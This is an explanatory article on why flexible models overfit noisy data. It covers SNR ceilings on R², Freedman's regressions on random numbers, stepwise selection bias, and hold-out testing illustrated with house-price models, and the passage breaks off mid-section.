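# Why flexible machine-learning models overfit in low signal-to-noise data, and how out-of-sample validation guards against it

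## Signal, noise and the test on new data

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, such as a house's size and location, to estimate something unknown, such as its price. It learns to do this from training data, which are past cases where both the facts and the outcome are known. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in those cases, so that it fits them well but predicts new cases worse than that fit suggested. Every method of learning from data runs this risk, which is greatest when the outcome is mostly unpredictable and the model is flexible enough to fit many different patterns. Because a model's performance in-sample, on the data that shaped it, overstates how well it will predict new cases, the usual protection is to test it out-of-sample, on data that played no part in fitting or choosing it.

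### How much there is to predict

Write the outcome as

y = f(x) + noise

where x stands for the inputs, or predictors, f(x) is the average outcome among cases with those inputs, and the noise is whatever remains. The noise need not be random in any deep sense. If a seller cut the price of a house because of a divorce, and the data hold no record of divorces, then the divorce is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two parts:

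SNR = variance of f(x) / variance of the noise

The best conceivable model predicts f(x) exactly, and the noise still remains as error. That puts a ceiling on R², the share of the outcome's variance for which the predictions account. If signal and noise are independent, the total variance is the sum of the two, and the highest possible R² is

1 − variance of noise / (variance of f(x) + variance of noise) = SNR / (1 + SNR)

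A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 allows an R² of at most 91%, an SNR of 1 at most 50%, and an SNR of 0.01 at most 1%. In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani use this limit to judge which ratios are realistic. In their experience, an R² of 50% is rare for noisy observational data and 20% is more typical. For financial returns, they would consider even an R² of 2% huge, which corresponds to an SNR of about 0.02.

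### Flexible models

A flexible model can take many different shapes, so its fitted values respond strongly to the particular data it is given. Some kinds come up again and again:

- Least squares regression gives every predictor a coefficient and picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data; it becomes flexible as the predictors multiply.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, which pulls them all towards zero.
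- The lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients instead, which sets many of them to exactly zero.
- A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors and predicts the average outcome of the group in which a case lands.
- A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training cases with a random choice of predictors at each split.
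- A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights between the units to bring the error down.

The penalties in ridge and lasso are forms of regularisation, meaning any constraint that makes a model respond less to its training data. The modeller has to choose how large to make the penalty, or how deep to let a tree grow, and the training data are a poor guide because the most flexible option nearly always fits them best.

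### Bias, variance and why noise makes flexibility expensive

Suppose a researcher could draw a fresh training set from the same source many times over and refit the model each time. For any one new case the predictions would scatter around some average. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, give the standard split of the expected squared error on new data:

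expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true f(x). A straight line fitted to a curved relationship, for example, is off in the same places each time it is refitted to new data. Variance is how much the predictions vary from one training set to the next. Noise is the error that no model can remove with the given predictors.

Variance grows with flexibility because each training outcome contains random noise. A rigid model bases each prediction on many cases, so most of the noise cancels, whereas a flexible model bases it on a few nearby cases, sometimes only one, so little cancels. The remaining noise is larger when the data are noisier and smaller when there are more cases to average over.

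For least squares one can put a size on this. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, works out how much error a planned study should expect on cases left out of the fit. With p predictors and n observations, and no observation with unusually influential inputs, having to estimate the coefficients adds

variance of noise × (p + 1) / (n − p − 1)

to the expected squared error. The top of the fraction counts the coefficients, including the intercept, and the bottom counts the observations to spare. What the predictors offer in return, compared with simply guessing the average outcome, is the variance of f(x). So least squares can expect to beat the average only if the SNR is larger than roughly (p + 1) / (n − p − 1). With 100 predictors and an SNR of 10, about 110 observations are enough. With 100 predictors and an SNR of 0.01, it takes more than 10,000.

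Regularisation therefore helps when signals are weak, by accepting some bias to remove a lot of variance. The right amount depends on the SNR. Hastie and colleagues compared the lasso with best subset selection, which finds the best-fitting combination of a given number of predictors and applies no shrinkage. The lasso predicted better in a simulation with an SNR of 0.7, while best subset selection predicted better in one with an SNR of 2 and uncorrelated predictors. Regularisation can't fully make up for a weak signal, though. In another of their simulations, with 200 observations and 100 predictors, the tuned lasso reached an R² of about 45% at an SNR of 1, where the maximum possible is 50%, but only 10% at an SNR of 0.25, where the maximum is 20%.

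### Effective degrees of freedom

Counting coefficients is a fair measure of flexibility for least squares and a bad one for almost everything else. A thousand heavily shrunken coefficients are less flexible than a thousand free ones, and a forest has no coefficients to count. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, start from the classical alternative, the effective degrees of freedom:

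df = (1 / variance of noise) × sum, over the training cases, of the covariance between the observed outcome and its fitted value

Effective degrees of freedom measure how closely each fitted value follows the outcome it is supposed to fit, including the noise in that outcome. For least squares, they equal p, the number of coefficients. For a model that interpolates, meaning that it fits all n training observations exactly, they equal n. Ridge regression can have far fewer effective degrees of freedom than coefficients. In a dataset of 620 people that Tipton analysed, a heavily penalised ridge regression on 1,821 predictors had about 30.

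Searching over sets of predictors also counts as flexibility. The lasso's effective degrees of freedom equal the average number of predictors it selects. Best subset selection can have far more degrees of freedom than selected predictors, because it also uses the data to choose among all the possible combinations. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) concludes that, for the same expected number of variables, best subset selection generally has a far more optimistic training error than the lasso.

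The link to optimism is exact. For any fitting method whatever, the expected gap between test error and training error is

2 × variance of noise × df / n

when the test consists of new outcomes at the same input values. Patil and colleagues point out the weakness of this measure for very large models. Every interpolating model scores n, yet some of them predict new cases well and others terribly (the error of some models even falls again as they grow past the point of interpolation, a pattern called double descent). They propose a version based on cases with new inputs, which can tell such models apart.

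### Training, validation and test data

A model's fit to its training data overstates how well it will predict new data, especially if the model is flexible, so measuring its performance requires other data. Researchers commonly divide their data into three parts. They fit models on the training set and use the validation set to choose between models or settings, such as the size of a ridge penalty. They use the test set, or hold-out, only once, at the end, to measure the chosen model's performance.

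Validation and test data need to be separate, even though neither is used to fit the model, because part of the best validation score is usually due to luck on those particular cases. That part is likely to grow with the number of candidate models. Duarte and colleagues say that nobody should ever use the test data to make decisions about the model.

Where data are scarce, cross-validation lets the same cases serve for both fitting and validation, though never at the same moment. With 1,000 cases, five-fold cross-validation goes like this:

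1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into five folds of 200.
2. Set the first fold aside, fit the model on the other 800 cases, predict the 200 and record the squared errors.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside in turn, fitting from scratch every time.
4. Average the 1,000 squared errors, each of which comes from a model fitted without the case in question.
5. Repeat the fitting and averaging for every candidate setting, on the same folds. Keep the setting with the lowest average error and refit it on all 1,000 cases.

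Cross-validation does not use the test set. Its results become unreliable if information from the held-out fold enters the fit, a problem called leakage. Shuffling time-ordered data is also a problem, because it lets a model train on data from after the period it predicts. Time-series cross-validation avoids this by fitting on earlier stretches and predicting later ones.

Cross-validation is also less reliable on the data where overfitting is worst. *Autotune* (Sadhukhan, Wilms and colleagues, 2025) notes that it loses accuracy when there are many predictors and the SNR is low. The paper introduces a method that estimates the noise level directly and uses it to set the lasso penalty. In 2,500 simulated datasets with 80 observations and 750 predictors, only five of which mattered, this method chose penalties with lower test error than cross-validation did. A likely reason is that the held-out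 errors are mostly noise, which hides small real differences between settings.

### Out-of-sample R² and its baseline

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, treat the out-of-sample R² as a comparison between two models, the one under test and a baseline forecast that ignores the predictors:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the model on new data / mean squared error of the baseline on new data)

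An R² of 0.05 means that the model cut the baseline's squared error by 5%. The maximum is 1, and there is no minimum. On the data used to fit it, a least-squares model cannot do worse than predicting the average outcome, because setting every slope coefficient to zero would give that prediction. This guarantee does not hold on new data. Coefficients fitted to noise move the predictions away from the average in ways unrelated to the new outcomes, which increases the errors and can make the R² negative.

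An out-of-sample R² can be interpreted only if the baseline is known. If an outcome has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, a model with a mean squared error of 4.4 on new data has an out-of-sample R² of −0.10 against a baseline that always predicts 5. The same model has an R² of 0.85 against a baseline that always predicts zero, which has a mean squared error of 29.

### A gap is normal, losing to the baseline is harmful

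Any model whose fitted values follow the training data at all has positive degrees of freedom, so the formula for the gap implies that it will, on average, do somewhat worse on test data. A drop in performance between training and test data therefore doesn't prove that a model has failed. Whether the model is worth using depends on how it compares with the baseline.

A least squares regression with 50 coefficients, fitted to 1,000 observations with a noise variance of 1, has an expected training error of 0.95 and an expected test error of 1.05 on new outcomes at the same inputs, whatever the strength of the signal. If the signal has a variance of 0.5, predicting the average outcome gives a baseline error of about 1.5. The model's R² then falls from 0.37 in-sample to 0.30 out-of-sample, which is still good. If the signal has a variance of 0.02, the baseline error is 1.02, and the R² falls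 from 0.07 in-sample to −0.03 out-of-sample. The gap between training and test error is 0.10 in both cases, but the second model predicts worse than the average does.

In Tipton's real dataset, smartphones logged 1,821 measures of behaviour for 620 people, and the task was to predict each person's sociability score on a questionnaire. The baseline is the average score, and each out-of-sample figure comes from leaving out one person at a time. For 25, 100 and 600 predictors, the in-sample column shows ordinary R², converted from the adjusted R² that Tipton reports.

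| Predictors | Least squares, in-sample R² | Least squares, out-of-sample R² | Ridge, out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | −0.009 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.27 | −0.171 | 0.079 |
| 600 | 0.97 | −155 | 0.051 |
| 1,821 | 1.00 | far below zero | 0.088 |

As predictors are added, the in-sample fit of least squares keeps improving, but its predictions start out useless and get much worse. The predictors still carry information: Tipton estimates that the first 100 explain between 7% and 20% of the variance in the population. Least squares would have needed them to explain 36% before it could expect to do better than predicting the average, partly because a few people with extreme values on some measures had a large influence on the fit. Ridge regression needed them to explain only about 2.5%.

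Even the failed model with 100 predictors made predictions that correlated 0.24 with the actual scores. It put people in roughly sensible order but spread them over far too wide a range, an error that ridge's shrinkage mostly corrects. So a negative out-of-sample R² means the predictions are poor as they stand, but it doesn't show that the predictors are worthless. A low positive R² can also understate how much the predictors could explain. All 1,821 measures together explain an estimated 22% of the variance in sociability, but ridge, trained on 620 people, recovered less than 9%.

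## Regressions on random numbers: what a model finds when there is nothing to find

*A Note on Screening Regression Equations*, a 1983 paper by the statistician David Freedman, examines what a regression finds in data that contain no signal. Every pattern a regression finds in such data is due to chance, so the fit shows how good a result noise alone can produce.

### Freedman's experiment

Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. He called the last column the outcome and the other 50 the predictors, although no column had anything to do with any other. Then he did what a researcher with a long list of possible explanations might do:

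1. Regress the outcome on all 50 predictors by least squares.
2. Keep the predictors whose coefficients are significant at the 25% level and drop the rest.
3. Regress the outcome on the survivors, using the same 100 rows.

A coefficient's significance depends on its t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. A useless predictor has a t-statistic above about 1.15 in absolute value a quarter of the time (the 25% level) and above about 2 only 5% of the time. The F-test assesses the regression as a whole, and its p-value is the probability of a fit at least as good as the one observed if all the predictors were useless.

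Freedman ran only ten repetitions. Raftery (1995) repeated the experiment in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, got similar results and published the figures for each step.

| | First regression | Second regression |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 50 | 21 |
| R² | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| Coefficients significant at 25% | 21 | 20 |
| Coefficients significant at 5% | 7 | 14 |

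Most researchers would hesitate over the first regression, but the second looks like a discovery, with six coefficients significant even at the 1% level. Raftery also ran the usual diagnostic checks, including those for outliers and curvature, and found nothing wrong. Freedman writes that the second regression seems to demonstrate a definite relationship "between noise and noise". Raftery adds that lists of 50 candidate variables are not unusual in sociology, and that many social researchers would feel confident presenting such findings.

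Raftery's random numbers produced somewhat more apparently significant predictors than most would. On average, 12 or 13 of 50 useless predictors reach the 25% level and two or three reach the 5% level, whereas Raftery had 21 and seven. But typical runs are also misleading. The blogger Alexej (2017) ran the experiment 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox*. From the first regression to the second, the average R² fell from 0.50 to 0.31, while the average p-value of the F-test fell from 0.50 to 0.011.

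### Why noise gives a high R²

Once one subtracts their mean, 100 outcomes can vary in 99 independent directions. Pure noise spreads itself evenly over all of them. Fifty predictors let least squares match whatever part of the outcome lies in 50 of those directions, so with p predictors and n observations the expected R² on pure noise is

p / (n − 1) = 50 / 99 ≈ 0.51

Ding (2024), in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*, gives the whole distribution of R², which has a standard deviation of 0.07 in this case. An R² below 0.35 would therefore be rare, even though the true value is zero. Ding also remarks that much empirical research reports an R² of at most 0.1 with many predictors, and wonders whether those researchers are chasing noise. With 1,000 observations, 100 random predictors are enough to produce an R² of 0.1.

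The F-test allows for this in the first regression. Its statistic is

F = (R² / p) / ((1 − R²) / (n − p − 1))

which comes to 1 when R² equals p / (n − 1). The average F in Alexej's first regressions was 1.05, and the p-values were as likely to be high as low, as they should be for useless predictors.

The screening step breaks the test. If the 50 predictors were exactly uncorrelated in the sample, each would contribute to R² in proportion to its squared t-statistic, and the quarter with the largest t-statistics would account for about 72% of the total. Keeping only those 12 or 13 would leave an R² of about 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the same number picked in advance. Chance correlations between the columns complicate this a little. Alexej's average R² was 0.31, while the R² in Ding's own 1,000 runs centred on 0.37. After screening, the F formula divides by the 12 or 13 predictors kept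 rather than the 50 searched, and Alexej's average F rose to 3.28.

Adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors, is misleading in the same way because it corrects only for the predictors that were kept. Calculated from Raftery's figures, it is 0.19 in the first regression and 0.37 in the second, so dropping 29 useless predictors nearly doubled it.

### What the regression does on new data

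For a new row of random numbers, the best forecast is zero, which has an expected squared error of 1, the variance of the noise. The first regression has a larger expected error because its 50 estimated coefficients differ from their true value of zero.

How far off are they? Ding gives the variance of a least squares coefficient as the noise variance divided by the predictor's own sum of squares, which is about 99 here, and then multiplied by

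1 / (1 − R² of that predictor regressed on all the others)

The predictors are random numbers too, so the other 49 "explain" about 49/99 of any one of them, just as they would the outcome. The multiplier is therefore about 2. Each coefficient ends up with a variance of about 0.02, and 50 of them add about 1 to the error of a prediction. When the predictors follow a bell curve, the exact average is

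added error = variance of noise × p / (n − p − 1)

or 50/49 ≈ 1.02 in this case. (Tipton's version of the formula has p + 1 on top because it includes the cost of estimating an intercept. Here the baseline forecast is zero and the model has no intercept.) The regression has an average squared error of 0.50 on its training data and 2.02 on new data, twice the error of forecasting zero. Its R² is 0.50 in-sample and −1.02 out-of-sample.

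Some of this added error arises because the inputs are new. With fresh outcomes at the same 100 rows of inputs, the added error would be only p / n, or 0.50. Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression*, used extensive simulations to study random inputs, after earlier work by Breiman on fixed ones. Random inputs are the relevant case whenever a model has to predict for people, houses or months that were not in its training data.

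A hold-out test would easily show that the first regression is overfit. On 100 fresh rows, its squared error would typically be about four standard errors worse than that of the zero forecast. Leave-one-out cross-validation would also reveal the overfitting, without any new data. Ding approximates the leave-one-out error by dividing the training error by (1 − p/n)², which gives 0.50 / 0.25 = 2.0, almost exactly right.

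Overfitting in the second regression is harder to detect. The same shortcut, applied to an R² of 0.31 with 12 or 13 predictors, gives an error of about 0.90, which would mean the model beat the zero forecast by 10%. The model's true error on new data is roughly 1.35. Cross-validation fails here because the screening used every row, including those later held out.

### Adding a weak signal

Suppose next that the predictors do carry some signal. With p predictors and n observations, least squares still beats a zero forecast only if the SNR is larger than p / (n − p − 1). Below that, estimating the coefficients adds more error than the signal removes. For a given SNR, this limits how many predictors a dataset can support.

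| SNR | Highest possible R² | Most predictors, 1,000 observations | Most predictors, 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 908 | 90,908 |
| 1 | 50% | 499 | 49,999 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 90 | 9,090 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9 | 990 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0 | 99 |

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the large-sample version of this rule. Least squares is worth using only if p/n, the R² it would get from pure noise, is below SNR / (1 + SNR), the highest R² that any model could reach. The rule assumes fewer predictors than observations, since larger models behave differently.

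With 1,000 observations and 50 predictors, estimating the coefficients adds about 0.053 (50/949) times the noise variance to the error, regardless of the signal's strength. The baseline in both columns is a forecast of zero.

| | SNR of 1 | SNR of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible R² | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Expected in-sample R² | 0.53 | 0.059 |
| Expected out-of-sample R² | 0.47 | −0.042 |

With the strong signal, the loss of accuracy is barely noticeable. With the weak one, the in-sample R² is six times the highest R² any forecast could truly achieve, and the forecasts are worse than predicting zero. Using fewer predictors doesn't help much either. Even if a modeller knew which five predictors carried the entire signal and used only those, the out-of-sample R² would be about 0.005, half of what is achievable.

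Including a predictor therefore reduces the expected prediction error if the variance it explains exceeds about 1/n of the noise variance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 observations. A predictor at that threshold has an expected t-statistic of 1. The t-statistics of useless predictors exceed 1 in absolute value about a third of the time, so no significance test can reliably separate the barely useful predictors from the useless ones. The useful predictors are much easier to detect in Ding's textbook example of overfitting, where ten of 40 predictors have a coefficient of 1, the noise has a variance of 1 and there are 200 observations. Each of those ten had an expected t-statistic of around 14. The training error fell with every predictor added, while the test error fell up to the tenth and then rose. With an unknown mix of weak predictors, one should expect to use few of them. Breiman and Freedman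 (1983) showed in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* that the number that minimises prediction error is a small fraction of the number of observations.

Ridge regression relaxes the limit. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues show that ridge with the best possible penalty beats plain least squares at every SNR and every ratio of predictors to observations. With that penalty, ridge can't do worse than forecasting zero, because a large enough penalty shrinks its forecasts to zero. However, nobody knows the best penalty in advance, and choosing it by validation is also difficult when the signal is weak.

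### What searching adds

Freedman's screening step was a mild form of search, and the general effect is easy to calculate. The probability that one useless predictor has a t-statistic larger than c falls off roughly like e^(−c²/2). With K useless predictors, the largest t-statistic will be around the value at which K × e^(−c²/2) equals 1, so

largest t-statistic ≈ √(2 ln K)

This is slightly too high, so it serves as a rough upper limit. It gives 2.8 for 50 predictors, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million, compared with typical values of about 2.5, 3.4 and 5.0. Values above 2 are usually considered significant.

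Raftery ran this kind of search on the same random table using stepwise regression, which adds or removes predictors one at a time according to their significance. It selected four predictors, with an R² of 0.18. All four were significant at the 5% level, and the two strongest had t-statistics of 2.84 and 2.80, very close to what the formula gives for 50 useless candidates. An F-test that ignored the search would give a probability of less than one in a thousand of getting such a fit by chance.

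The economist Michael Lovell ran a similar experiment in the same year as Freedman, choosing the best two of a set of useless predictors. He proposed a rule of thumb for correcting the result, which econometrics notes from Reed College pass on to students. If a researcher picks the best k of c candidates and reports a significance level of α, the true level is about

1 − (1 − α)^(c/k)

For the best four of 50 at a reported 5%, that comes to 47%.

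A search over many predictors can miss a real signal as well as turn up a false one. With 1,000 observations, a predictor with an SNR of 0.01 has an expected t-statistic of √(1,000 × 0.01), or about 3.2. The best of 999 useless predictors will typically reach 3.4, so the real predictor fails to rank first more often than not.

Even when a search selects a weak but real predictor, it tends to exaggerate the effect, because the predictor usually has to look stronger than it is to be selected. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated datasets of 40 observations in which one predictor had a true coefficient of 0.05 and seven had no effect. When stepwise regression selected the real predictor, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. In another simulation, with 20 useless predictors and the software's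 default 15% cut-off for selection, the 95% confidence intervals of the selected coefficients contained the true value only 41.9% of the time. With a 5% cut-off they would never contain it, because a predictor would be selected only if its interval excluded zero, which is the true value.

Lukacs and colleagues recommend instead averaging the coefficients over a set of candidate models, giving more weight to models with better support and counting a predictor's coefficient as zero in models that omit it. In the simulation with 20 useless predictors, they averaged over every possible combination, more than a million models. Intervals from the averaged model contained the true value about 95% of the time. The weak effect was estimated at 0.031, too small instead of much too large. Like ridge, the method shrinks coefficients towards zero. For real scientific questions, they advise starting from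 a smaller set of models that are reasonable given past research or theory, instead of using every combination.

*Stepwise selection of variables in regression is Evil* (2024), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, reports that stepwise regression is still fairly popular despite these problems, and warns that they get worse with small samples and low R². According to *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* (1992), by L. S. Freedman (not David Freedman), Pee and Midthune, false positives become a practical concern at one candidate variable for every four observations. Statisticians are still working on tests that allow for an earlier selection step. For example, *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) works out how an F-test on some of the coefficients behaves given the data behind an F-test on all of them.

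A flexible learner searches internally, so its search is harder to see than in stepwise regression, where a reader can ask how many variables the researcher tried. To choose its first split on Freedman's table, a decision tree would try all 99 ways of cutting the 100 rows into a low group and a high group on each of the 50 predictors, for a total of 4,950 cuts. It would keep the cut that best separates the average outcomes of the two groups. Neighbouring cuts produce nearly the same groups, so these amount to far fewer than 4,950 independent tries. The largest t-statistic should therefore fall between 2.8, the guide for 50 tries, and 4.1, the guide for 4,950.

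A split with a t-statistic in that range has an in-sample R² of 7% to 15%, whereas a single cut chosen in advance would average 1%. The tree then repeats the search within each group, on fewer rows. The finished tree shows only the few splits the search chose, not the thousands it rejected, so the number of splits is a poor guide to the tree's effective degrees of freedom.

### How much fresh data a test needs

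A hundred fresh rows are plenty for exposing a regression that doubles the error. Confirming that a weak signal is real takes many more.

Imagine the most favourable case, a forecast that equals f(x) exactly. For each new observation, compare its squared error with that of a zero forecast. The difference is

y² − (y − f(x))² = f(x)² + 2 × f(x) × noise

The first term on the right is the gain from having the forecast, and on average it equals the variance of the signal. The second averages zero but swings widely, with a standard deviation of twice the signal's standard deviation times the noise's. When the signal is weak, that second term is practically all the variation there is. Over n independent observations the expected t-statistic is then

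t ≈ √(n × SNR) / 2

An R² of 0.5% corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 0.005. At that ratio, reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes about 3,200 observations, or 267 years of monthly data.

A test on the covariance of forecast and outcome needs fewer observations. It averages the product y × f(x), which equals f(x)² + f(x) × noise, so the gain is the same and the random part is half the size. The expected t-statistic doubles to √(n × SNR), and about 800 observations are enough. But this test ignores whether the forecasts are the right size. The failed least squares model in Tipton's smartphone data would do well on it, because its predictions correlated 0.24 with people's actual scores, even though they were less accurate than predicting the average.

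Both figures are optimistic. An expected t-statistic of 2 means that the actual one falls short of 2 about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, the numbers rise to about 6,400 and 1,600. Also, no real model equals f(x), and the estimation error in its forecasts reduces the gain and makes it more variable. The five-predictor regression from earlier, fitted to 1,000 observations with an SNR of 0.01, captured half of the available signal. Comparing its squared errors with those of a zero forecast would take about 9,600 new observations to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, almost ten times the size of the training set, while a perfect forecast would need 1,600.

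Validation data are scarce too, so the search effect also appears when a modeller chooses among forecasts by their validation scores. Suppose there are 1,000 validation observations, an SNR of 0.005 and 100 candidate forecasts, of which one is perfect and the other 99 are useless and unrelated to each other. When the forecasts are scored by covariance, the perfect one has an expected t-statistic of 2.2, but the best of the useless ones typically reaches 2.5. The perfect forecast therefore ranks first only about 40% of the time. The same problem arises in picking the best of many trading backtests. With only one useless rival, the perfect forecast would rank first about 94% of the time on the same observations, so a modeller with weak signals and little data can gain a lot by ruling out candidates before looking at the validation scores.

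## House prices: why machine learning leans on a hold-out test more than econometrics did

House values, unlike Freedman's table, contain plenty of signal, so they show what a hold-out test is for when a flexible model has something real to learn. In *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) used 150 variables, such as the number of rooms, the floor area and the region, to predict the log value of each of 51,808 owner-occupied homes in the 2011 American Housing Survey. They trained on 10,000 homes chosen at random and held out the other 41,808.

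### Training fit and hold-out fit

The figures below come from Mullainathan and Spiess's article and its online appendix. The baseline is the average log value. Boosted trees are a sum of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The ensemble is a weighted combination of a tree, the lasso and the forest.

| Method | In-sample R² | Hold-out R² | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
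| Least squares | 47.3% | 41.7% | 5.6 |
| Tree, default settings | 35.5% | 34.4% | 1.1 |
| Tree, depth tuned | 39.6% | 34.5% | 5.1 |
| Tree, depth and minimum group size tuned | 45.6% | 39.9% | 5.7 |
| Lasso | 46.0% | 43.3% | 2.7 |
| Boosted trees | 52.5% | 43.8% | 8.7 |
| Random forest | 85.1% | 45.5% | 39.6 |
| Ensemble | 80.4% | 45.9% | 34.5 |

The best hold-out score implies an SNR of at least 0.85, which is high compared with most social or financial data. Even so, in-sample scores are a poor guide to hold-out performance. Least squares scores higher than the lasso in-sample but lower on the hold-out. The gap between in-sample and hold-out scores is no better as a guide. The default tree has the smallest gap and the worst hold-out score, while the forest has by far the largest gap and the best hold-out score of any single method.

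Mullainathan and Spiess chose each method's settings by eight-fold cross-validation within the 10,000 training homes. Tuning the tree's depth and minimum group size raised its hold-out R² by more than five points over the software's defaults. But they didn't use the cross-validated score as the final measure of performance. The best score among many settings is partly luck, so it tends to be too high. It also comes from models fitted on only seven-eighths of the training homes, which makes it slightly too low. Finally, it averages over eight fitted models, none of which is the one that will make the predictions.

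They call keeping the hold-out separate the "firewall principle". The ensemble needed a further precaution inside the training set. If they had set its weights using in-sample fitted values, the forest would have received far too much weight because of its 85% in-sample fit. They instead drew new folds and used only each model's predictions for homes it had not seen.

The hold-out also has to be large. The 95% interval for R² runs from 43.6% to 47.5% for the forest and from 39.7% to 43.7% for least squares. With a hold-out a tenth of the size, each interval would extend about six points either side of the estimate, more than the gap between least squares and the ensemble, although comparing the models on the same homes cancels some of that uncertainty. The intervals are wide partly because the cheapest fifth of homes accounts for about two-thirds of every model's squared error. The forest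 predicts these homes hardly better than least squares does. Its advantage comes from the middle of the market, where it cuts the squared error by about a quarter.

### Why the forest's gap does no harm

A forest predicts a home's value as a weighted average of the values of training homes that landed in the same groups. Each training home is in the random resample for about 63% of the trees. In those trees, the home's fitted value is an average of its own recorded value, including the noise, and often only a few others.

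A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a training home's own value has weight w in its fitted value, and the rest of the weight goes to what the forest would have predicted without that home. Then

training error = (1 − w)² × error on new homes

The forest left 14.9% of the variance unexplained in training and 54.5% in the hold-out, so (1 − w)² is about 0.27 and w, the weight of a home's own price in its fitted value, is about 0.48. Adding up the weights over 10,000 homes gives about 4,800 effective degrees of freedom. The same calculation gives about 490 for least squares, which is plausible for 150 variables because a categorical variable needs a coefficient for each category.

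None of the forest's 700 trees was trained on a new home's value, so the forest cannot simply reproduce it. Noise in the training homes still affects the prediction, but different trees group the new home with different neighbours, so much of the noise cancels in the average. The high in-sample R² therefore reflects how the forest fits its training homes and has little bearing on how well it predicts the values of other homes.

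Whether a forest can be this flexible and still predict well depends on the SNR. If its prediction for a new home is an equal average of 50 training homes, the noise left in that average has 0.02 times the original noise variance. That is small compared with the signal variance at an SNR of 0.85, but twice the signal variance at an SNR of 0.01. In that second case, the forest would do worse than predicting the overall average for every home, unless tuning made it average over much larger groups.

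### Predicting outcomes and estimating coefficients

Econometrics, the statistical side of economics, is mostly used to estimate how variables are related rather than to predict outcomes. A labour economist may want to know how much an extra year of schooling raises wages without wanting to predict any particular person's wage. Mullainathan and Spiess describe machine learning as a tool for finding ŷ, the predicted outcome, and much of economics as concerned with β, the coefficient that links one variable to another.

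The survey records the value of each hold-out home, so anyone can compare it with the prediction. No dataset records the true effect of schooling on wages, so economists can't check an estimate of it this way and have to rely on assumptions about how the data arose. The usual procedure builds on those assumptions. The researcher uses theory to choose the variables and the form of the equation before looking at the data, then estimates a few coefficients. A formula gives each one a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample.

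In that procedure, the expected gap between test and training error is small and known in advance. For a regression with four coefficients on 10,000 homes, it is 2 × 4 / 10,000, or 0.08%, of the noise variance. The researcher would learn almost nothing new about the fit from a hold-out, and would lose data that could have made the coefficients more precise.

The formulas stop working when researchers use the same data to choose the model and fit it, as Freedman's screening step showed. The problem is worse for a tuned forest, which has no list of discarded variables to correct for. Mullainathan and Spiess note that theory rarely gives the sampling distribution of such a model, and that the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by resampling the old one, fails in many cases that involve tuning. They can still treat the finished model as fixed and average its squared errors over 41,808 held-out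 homes. The formula for the standard error of an average is among the most reliable in statistics. Machine learning therefore uses a standard error for the prediction error on new data instead of for a coefficient.

The best-known statement of this divide is by Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed the random forest. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes two cultures. One assumes that a given random process, the data model, generated the data, while the other uses algorithms and treats the process as unknown. He argues that statisticians' near-exclusive commitment to data models had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions, and had kept them from working on interesting problems. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, agrees that Breiman identified real flaws in the traditional culture, but says that the computer scientists of the 1990s largely ignored traditional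 statistics.

Kelly and Xiu (2023) make a similar argument for finance in *Financial Machine Learning*. They define machine learning as a varied collection of large prediction models, together with regularisation and efficient ways of searching through many specifications. Following Breiman, they say it differs from traditional statistics mainly in its aim, which is to maximise predictive accuracy when the data model is unknown rather than to estimate a known model and test hypotheses about it. They think machine learning is useful because analysts never really know the right structure.

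The line between machine learning and econometrics is not sharp, as Kelly and Xiu say. Machine learning is a set of procedures for estimating statistical models, and econometricians have studied model selection for decades. Machine learning made the search for a model central to the work. Economists rarely pick one model on principle and estimate it only once, as Athey (2019) acknowledges in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, although textbooks describe the work that way. An economist who tries twenty specifications and publishes one has done what a tuning algorithm does, but without a validation set and without reporting the search.

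Economic forecasters adopted out-of-sample tests long before machine learning was popular. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, trace formal tests of forecast accuracy back to the mid-1990s. They credit machine learning with bringing held-out data into every stage of model building, including the choice of settings and of a network's architecture. When they forecast the distribution of US unemployment a month ahead from a large set of economic indicators, regularisation was essential, while making the model nonlinear helped only a little.

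### Equally good predictions from different variables

The lasso that predicted house values did not use the number of dining rooms, but this doesn't prove that dining rooms have no effect on price, given everything else about the home. Mullainathan and Spiess tested whether a lasso's choice of variables supports that kind of conclusion. They divided all 51,808 homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a separate lasso to each, keeping the penalty the same so that any differences would come from the fitting and not from the tuning.

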